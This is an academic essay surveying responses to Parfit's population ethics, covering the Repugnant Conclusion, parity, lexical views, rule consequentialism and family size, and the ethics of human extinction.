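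A series of worlds can lead from A to Short-Lived Z. Every life in the series is as good, minute by minute, as the lives in A, but each world has more people and shorter lives than the one before. Since only the amount of life changes, Fanciullo thinks that each world is better than the last by a precise amount. In the final world, each person lives for one ecstatic minute. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes, so a little over 42 trillion of these people would have more excellent life in total than a million people who each live to eighty.

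Fanciullo then adds a hundred drab years to each of these lives and scatters the minute of ecstasy across those years. Nobody loses anything, and everyone gains years that are worth living, so this should be another improvement. It follows that an outcome in which a vast number of people live long, drab lives, each with one minute of ecstasy in total, would be better than A. The extra minute can hardly make much difference to someone who finds Drab Z repugnant.

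Adding the drab years is hard to resist, because it involves no trade-off. Parfit had better grounds for resisting the series that leads to Short-Lived Z. The dual principle implies that giving each person more is in one way better, even when the quality of life is the same, so we cannot assume that the world with more excellent life in total is better. Quality also might not stay the same as lives become so short. Fanciullo suggests that each person could have a one-minute slice of a life in A, complete with memories of the rest. That may satisfy a hedonist. But if bringing up a child well is one of the best things in life, a false memory of having done so is no substitute for actually doing it, which takes years.

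### Slight differences and small chances

Thornley raises a more general problem in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. Anyone who holds a lexical view must accept either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. Radical incompleteness means, roughly, that some populations remain unranked against populations of slightly worse lives, however many of those lives we add. Parfit accepted widespread imprecision to avoid a sharp break between neighbouring lives, so he is committed to something like radical incompleteness.

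Thornley argues that Archimedean views, on which quantity can always make up for quality, face a dilemma analogous to the one facing lexical views. If so, the problem of slight differences gives us little reason to prefer Archimedean views, even for someone willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

Arrhenius's proofs that no theory can meet every requirement assume that we can get from any level of well-being to any other in a finite number of slight steps. A defender of lexical views might deny that such steps connect the best lives to the drabbest, in which case a lexical view may escape the theorems. Thornley (2021) blocks this reply with new theorems about risk that do not need the assumption. Even if no life were only slightly worse than an excellent one, an excellent life could have a one-in-a-billion chance of turning out drab, and we could raise that chance by tiny amounts.

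### Parity

Ruth Chang, whose work suggested the example of Einstein and Bach, thinks that Parfit misdescribed what he had found. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that imprecise equality lacks the defining features of equality. Everything is exactly as good as itself, and if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. Neither holds for imprecise equality. Chang concludes that it is a fourth basic relation, besides better, worse and equally good, and calls it being on a par.

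Chang explains parity by distinguishing the size of a difference in value from its direction. When one thing is better than another, the difference has a size and favours one of them, whereas equally good things have no difference in value. Mozart and Michelangelo differ greatly in how they were creative, but the difference favours neither, so they may be on a par as creative artists. Chang also thinks that very different things can be exactly equal, which Parfit denied. For example, coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be equally enjoyable, if enjoyment is too crude for finer comparisons.

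If some worlds in the Continuum Argument are only on a par with the ones before them, we can break the chain of improvements without appealing to lexical superiority, which Chang thinks is an advantage. Even if upper-middle-class lives include certain higher goods that middle-class lives lack, it is doubtful that *no* number of middle-class lives could be better than a given number of upper-middle-class ones. With parity, we can allow that enough middle-class lives would be better and still deny that each step down the series is an improvement.

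But breaking the chain blocks only one argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. To reject the conclusion itself, we have to say that, for some population of excellent lives, no number of lives barely worth living would be better. This is already a weak lexical claim about A and Z. Chang can avoid such claims about lives that are closer in quality, which is an advantage, but some version of Jensen's problem will remain.

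In a later essay, *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang extends the solution to arguments about having one more cigarette or enduring slightly more pain, and says that Parfit's lexical imprecision cannot answer all arguments of this kind. Their dispute matters less for the third argument, because we still have to deny that B is better than Raised A Plus, whether the two are on a par or imprecisely equal.

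### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers have reluctantly accepted the Repugnant Conclusion. They may say that it seems repugnant because we cannot imagine very large numbers, and so overlook how much good many billions of modest lives could contain. Parfit agreed that we make such mistakes, as when we underestimate what natural selection can achieve over millions of years. But he thought that people who believe that *no* number of drab lives would be better than A can understand that belief without imagining any particular number.

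The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is stronger when it rests on the problems with the alternatives. Nebel, whose thesis Parfit supervised, observes that the rivals to the total view have consequences that seem even more implausible, and that no rival is accepted by more than a handful of philosophers. Arrhenius's theorems also support this case, since they show that we can avoid the conclusion only by giving up something else that nearly everyone believes.

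Parfit weighed the implausibility of rejecting each premise against the repugnance of the conclusion, one argument at a time. But someone who adopts his view has to accept the combined implausibility of denying that B is better than Raised A Plus, that Y is better than Alpha, and perhaps that any number of drab lives could be better than one excellent life. Arrhenius notes that even if denying (I) is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, there may be an even less implausible way to avoid that conclusion.

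The view also becomes harder to accept as its scope widens. At the end of the paper, Parfit says we can justifiably believe that many people with a high quality of life would be better than many more whose lives would be well worth living but of much lower quality. It is easy to prefer A to a world of basking lizards, but much less obvious that we should prefer it to a far larger world of people who love their families, enjoy their work and never produce or appreciate anything great.

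## From better outcomes to right acts when the population varies

Principles about having children, burning fuel or saving for later generations affect who will live and how many people there will be. To find out which such principles are optimific, we have to rank populations of different sizes. The total view, the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle and Parfit's Imprecise Lexical View rank them differently. (On the Imprecise Lexical View, enough excellent lives are better than any number of much less good ones, and many closer comparisons are imprecise.) People who accept the Triple Theory but rank populations differently can therefore disagree about which acts are wrong.

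### Two principles about family size

Suppose everyone will accept one of two principles. Under the Restraint Principle, people should have few children and use resources slowly, so that later generations can live as well as earlier ones. Under the Growth Principle, people should have as many children as they can bring up to have lives worth living. For simplicity, suppose also that people will follow the principle they accept, and that everyone living under the same principle will be equally well off.

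If everyone accepts Restraint, a billion people will live at level 100. The effects of Growth depend on how quickly the quality of life falls as the population rises. Growth might lead to 1.5 billion people at level 75, or to 200 billion at level 10. The table gives the optimific principle in each case. For the Dual Principle, which has no fixed weights, the table uses the total multiplied by each person's level.

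| Ranking | Growth leads to 1.5 billion at 75 | Growth leads to 200 billion at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Growth | Growth |
| Dual Principle, with these weights | Restraint | Growth |
| Imprecise Lexical View | Both | Restraint |

The total under Restraint is 100 billion. Under Growth it is 112.5 billion if people are at 75 and 2,000 billion if they are at 10, so the total view favours Growth in both cases. If we multiply each total by people's level, Restraint scores 10,000 billion, which is more than Growth's score of roughly 8,400 billion with people at 75 but less than its 20,000 billion with people at 10. If we multiplied by the square of the level instead, Restraint would be better in both cases.

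On the Imprecise Lexical View, the result depends on what the lives are like. If people at level 10 have no art, science or deep friendships, even 200 billion of them cannot make up for the loss. People at level 75 might still have most of the best things in life. The two outcomes could then be imprecisely equally good. If neither outcome is worse than any alternative, both principles are optimific.

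These differences affect what people may do. Imagine a couple who could bring up five children well but stop at two. If Growth is the only optimific principle and also passes the other two tests, they act wrongly. If Restraint meets those conditions instead, a couple who have the fifth child act wrongly.

*Reasons and Persons* contains a similar problem about resources, which Beard and Kaczmarek retell. People live very well for two thousand years, until the Earth's surface becomes uninhabitable. Their descendants survive in caves, with lives barely worth living. If the earlier people accept a slightly lower quality of life, they can stock the caves so that people live equally well there for another two thousand years. With a greater sacrifice, they can provide smaller benefits for longer. In the last version, they give up almost everything so that people in the caves get a tiny benefit for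 millions of years.

A principle that required every sacrifice that brought a much larger total benefit would lead to that last version. Beard and Kaczmarek think the Imprecise Lexical View blocks even the first step, because stocking the caves would make the best lives slightly worse, and so the outcome would be no better than if the caves were left empty. But it is hard to believe that the people on the surface may refuse a slight loss when their descendants would gain so much. Someone who accepts Parfit's ranking could instead claim that these people ought to stock the caves even though the outcome would be no better.

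### When we ought to bring about the worse outcome

Parfit allowed for such claims in his reply to the Up Down Argument. He thought World Alpha, where about one person in a million has an excellent life and everyone else is at level 1, was better than World Y, where everyone is at level 2. But he suggested that if we had to choose between them, perhaps we ought to bring about Y, because we would then be giving the same number of people a greater sum of well-being, shared more equally.

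On this view, if we could also bring about World A, whose much smaller population is at level 100, we ought to choose A, even though Parfit thought Alpha better than A as well. When Y is possible, choosing Alpha would be unfair to the people at the bottom. There is no similar objection to choosing A over Y, because that would not give the same number of people a smaller or less equal sum. Parfit recommended this view to act consequentialists who find it hard to deny that Y is better than Alpha. If they gave up act consequentialism, they could express their concern for equality as a claim about what we ought to do.

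Case Five separates the goodness of outcomes from the rightness of acts in a different way. There are two possible outcomes:

- Jack lives to seventy and Jane lives to eighty.
- Jack lives to seventy-one and Sally lives to sixty.

Only one of the two women, Jane or Sally, will ever exist. Parfit first supposes that neither they nor Jack have been born. He thinks it would be better if Jack lived to seventy and Jane to eighty, because one extra year for Jack matters less than the twenty more years that Jane would live than Sally. He then supposes that Jack is seventy and about to die, and that we can either give him another year or cause Jane rather than Sally to exist later. Many people would now think that we ought to save Jack.

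Parfit found this belief fairly plausible, but he denied that the ranking of the outcomes could have changed, because how good an outcome is cannot depend on when we consider it. If we ought to save Jack, we ought to do so even though things will go worse. Parfit compared this to the belief that we ought to save our own children instead of a larger number of strangers' children, which people can hold without thinking it better that more children die.

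In an unpublished draft that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Parfit makes a similar claim about ancient Greece. Slavery helped make the Greeks' achievements in poetry, philosophy and mathematics possible. He suggests that the Greeks ought to have abolished it even if this would have prevented most of those achievements, and even if the resulting history would have been only imprecisely as good as the actual one.

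Parfit did not think we could always favour people who are alive now. If we save them from harm instead of saving future people from greater harms, and each later generation does the same, the quality of life will keep falling. He warned that we and our successors "might together wreck the Earth".

The Triple Theory can explain how far we may favour living people. A principle that always let us do so would have terrible results if everyone accepted it, so it could not be optimific. A narrower principle that required us to rescue people like Jack might be optimific, because we might be worse off living among people who could calmly let someone die so that a longer-lived stranger would be born. This reasoning resembles Parfit's argument that the optimific principles would let parents give priority to their children, but it does not similarly support favouring present people in energy policy.

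The duty to bring about Y is harder to reconcile with the theory. If Alpha is better, a principle that requires Y makes things go worse each time people follow it. Parfit could say that a general commitment to sharing equally does enough good elsewhere to make the principle optimific. Without such a benefit, choosing Alpha would not be wrong under the Triple Theory.

### More than one best principle

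In the first column of the table, the Imprecise Lexical View made both Restraint and Growth optimific. This is a problem for the Kantian condition, which requires a principle to be the only relevant one that everyone could rationally will. If neither outcome is worse, everyone may have sufficient reasons to choose either principle. Neither principle would then meet this condition, so neither could make any act wrong, and the theory would allow a couple to have no children or ten.

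That might be acceptable for family size, but the problem could arise much more widely. Parfit believed that truths about relative value are imprecise in most important cases. If many sets of principles are imprecisely equally good, the theory may give little guidance about large parts of morality. In *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, Portmore (2015) defines the ideal code as the one whose adoption has greater expected value than that of any other. Read literally, this definition has the same problem, because if two codes are imprecisely equal and better than the rest, neither is ideal.

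Parfit's 2017 reply to Kirchin suggests a solution. Kirchin had asked why Parfit used "best" in a singular sense. Parfit answered that several things can be best if none is worse than any of the others, and that such things form a single class. He could not make sense of a stronger plural use, in which two things are each better than everything else, because each would then have to be better than the other.

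He was discussing the word "best" there, not the uniqueness of principles, but one could extend his answer. Perhaps only the class of best principles must be unique, and an act is wrong if every principle in that class disallows it. Restraint and Growth would both forbid creating a child whose life would be full of suffering, so this would still be wrong. A couple who could bring up five children well could have either two or five, since each choice is permitted by one of the principles.

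This proposal needs an addition when people have to act together. If half a community accepts a principle of saving a forest and the other half accepts a principle of clearing it for farms, the result may be worse than if everyone had accepted either one. The addition might be a further principle that people should follow whichever of the best principles their community has adopted.

Parfit thought we could still have duties when outcomes are only imprecisely comparable. Elsewhere in the draft that discusses ancient Greece, he imagined that global warming would kill many people and that its bad effects would predictably be greater than its good ones. He wrote that this could be enough to give us a duty to prevent it, even if the two possible futures were so hard to compare that neither was worse overall. The Triple Theory can include this duty if all the best principles require it. But if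 a principle permitting the warming is also among the best, the duty needs some other basis.

Uniqueness may also fail when the ranking is precise. In Lifeboat, the people who would die under the worse principle could not rationally choose it because they have strong personal reasons to reject it. The selfish energy policy has no such victims. People alive now gain from it, and people born under it would not exist without it. If each of us may rationally keep our own life instead of saving two strangers, a woman born under the policy could perhaps rationally choose the principle that led to her existence. Everyone might then be able to will both the selfish principle and the better one.

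Parfit could reply that the choice belongs only to people alive now, whose slight gains do not give them sufficient reason to choose such a bad future. That is plausible, but his formula refers to what everyone could rationally will. He could instead insist that the impartial reasons are decisive even for the people who owe their lives to the policy. This would require a stronger claim about these reasons than he used in Lifeboat.

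### The freedom to have no children

Parfit's late view makes it harder to explain why people may choose to have no children. If happy lives make the world better, a couple who could have a happy child may make things go worse by not having one. The No Complainants Claim would remove the difficulty, because nobody can wrong a child who never exists. But the claim also seems to permit the selfish energy policy. Parfit wrote that he would return to the claim, but he died the day after submitting the unfinished paper.

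Philosophers disagree about what can replace it. *Population and Having Children Now* presents the commonsense view that we have no general obligation to promote happiness, and that people may have the children they want if those children have decent prospects and nobody else suffers injury. Hereth (2023) argues in *What You're Rejecting When You're Expecting* that if having children is generally permissible, it is also generally obligatory.

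Mulgan (2009), in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, defends the freedom to choose whether to have children on consequentialist grounds. He starts from two judgments that he thinks any acceptable theory must respect, that it is wrong to create, for no good reason, a child whose life contains nothing but suffering, and that nobody is obligated to have children or not to have them. An act consequentialist can easily accept the first judgment but not the second. She must have a child if that would do the most good, and must not if she could do more good by giving the money the child would cost to charity. Mulgan thinks affluent people would usually have to give the money away.

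Mulgan instead judges acts by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. He ranks outcomes by total well-being, yet concludes that the best code leaves people free to decide whether to have children. He borrows an example from Hooker, whose nephew refuses to have children. We should ask what would happen if everyone felt free to refuse. Many people would still have children because they want them, so humanity would not die out, as it would if everyone actually refused. Mulgan adds that people's lives generally go better when they make such important decisions for themselves.

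The total view favoured Growth in the table only because the example assumed that people would simply follow the rule they accepted. If teaching people that they must have large families made enough of them miserable, a rule that left them free could have better results even on the total view.

Mulgan's argument depends on judging rules by the effects of accepting them. Nebel proposed judging them by what would happen if everyone followed them. But people follow a permission to remain childless whatever they do, so everyone follows it both in a world where all couples have children and in one where nobody does. To assess the permission, we have to predict what people who accept it will want.

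Mulgan also argues from the limits of moral teaching that the code should not include the No Difference View. Suppose that Debbie and Sally each decide on a whim to have a child in winter, although a child born in summer would have a better life. Because of their medical conditions, Sally would have the same child in either season, but Debbie would have a different child in summer. On the No Difference View, the two choices are equally wrong. Mulgan argues that people could not internalise this view, because it requires complete impartiality and we care about particular people. The best code would still forbid planting a bomb that will explode in two centuries, even if planting it changes who will be alive then.

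If Mulgan is right, Sally's choice might be more seriously wrong under the optimific principles than Debbie's, even if the two outcomes were equally bad. That result would be a problem for Parfit, who accepted the No Difference View about acts as well as outcomes. It would fit better with his suggestion that we may have to save Jack because he already exists.

Weinberg, reviewing Mulgan's book *Future People*, is suspicious of its appeal to what people can be taught. Mulgan rejects counterintuitive rules because teaching them would be too great a burden, then claims his theory's fit with our intuitions as a point in its favour. Weinberg points out that children brought up with more demanding rules might find them perfectly intuitive, and that such rules could be worth the burden of teaching them. Mulgan replies to this kind of criticism that morality is for creatures like us and should depend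 on deep facts about human nature. This answers the complaint that his appeal to teaching is arbitrary, but doesn't supply the evidence Weinberg asks for about how great the burden would be.

The book's own rule about having children is fairly permissive. People may have a child, but need not, if they are very sure that its life will be worth living and reasonably sure that its life will be successful and autonomous by the standards of their culture. Weinberg finds the rule reasonable but thinks it might be more persuasive if Mulgan argued for it directly. Clare's case would be a hard test for the rule, since a child who lives to forty could well meet both conditions.

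Hooker's answer about his nephew works only if enough other people, but not too many, want children. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, argues that very low fertility could eventually lead to extinction, while excessive fertility would prevent the best consequences in other ways. A rule consequentialist could respond by restricting people's freedom, but this would weaken one of the theory's advantages over act consequentialism.

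The choices of one generation can also limit the choices of the next. If each generation is a tenth larger than the one before, the population will be almost fourteen thousand times larger after a hundred generations. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that because fertility above the replacement level cannot last, any universal right to have children must have limits. One limit comes from equality, and the other from the need for people's rights to be compatible. This argument supports something like Restraint without ranking large and small populations, though it does not determine how large a stable population should be.

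The reason Hooker's nephew is free would not hold in every future. In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan imagines that humanity's extinction is unavoidable and imminent, though not immediate. The freedom to have children could then no longer be justified by its contribution to humanity's survival. A rule consequentialist would have to ask how good the last children's lives would be, and how having or not having them would affect everyone else.

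### A generation that ends human history

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since the survivors' descendants could live on Earth for another billion years.

Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the Imprecise Lexical View can reverse this judgment. If the survivors' descendants would all have lives barely worth living, even millions of years of such lives could not make up for losing the best things in life. The greater loss would then come when peace ended. Parfit expected later generations to have more of the best things, so he could accept this and still regard extinction as a disaster.

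In one of Parfit's examples, people choose to live for a thousand years but can then no longer have children, so humanity would end without anyone dying early. Parfit considered the pessimistic defence that having children is wrong because most lives contain so much suffering. He thought this view had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors could prevent most suffering. He concluded that the choice would be wrong.

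Suppose that eight billion people each live for a thousand years, or eight trillion years in total. If humanity instead continued for a million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living to eighty, the total would be a thousand times as large. A life of a thousand years is only twelve and a half times as long as a life of eighty. If we multiply the total by each person's share, as in the table, survival is eighty times better. The Imprecise Lexical View gives a less certain result, since a thousand-year life might contain achievements or relationships that no shorter life could. Someone who thought these goods lexically better could deny that extinction would be worse.

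If survival is better, the permission that protects Hooker's nephew fails in this case. If everyone accepted it and felt free to choose the long life, everyone would choose it, and human history would end. The optimific principles would have to require at least some people to live shorter lives and have children. The principles might require a lottery to select these people, or let most people take the treatment only after they had brought up a family.

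It is less clear whether people could reasonably reject such a principle. Those who have to live shorter lives could object that they would each lose over nine hundred years. The permission would harm nobody who will exist under it, so the objection to it must be that things would go much worse. Parfit added this kind of objection to Scanlon's theory, but he had used it against an energy policy that was only somewhat better for the people who chose it. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) considers a related argument by Hooker, that the burden of teaching everyone a rule to prevent disasters limits how demanding the rule can be. The paper argues that this limit does not apply to reducing threats to humanity's survival, but that the demands need not be alarming, because removing lasting global harms also improves our chances of surviving. In Parfit's example,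 by contrast, people can secure humanity's survival only by giving up most of the life they could have had.
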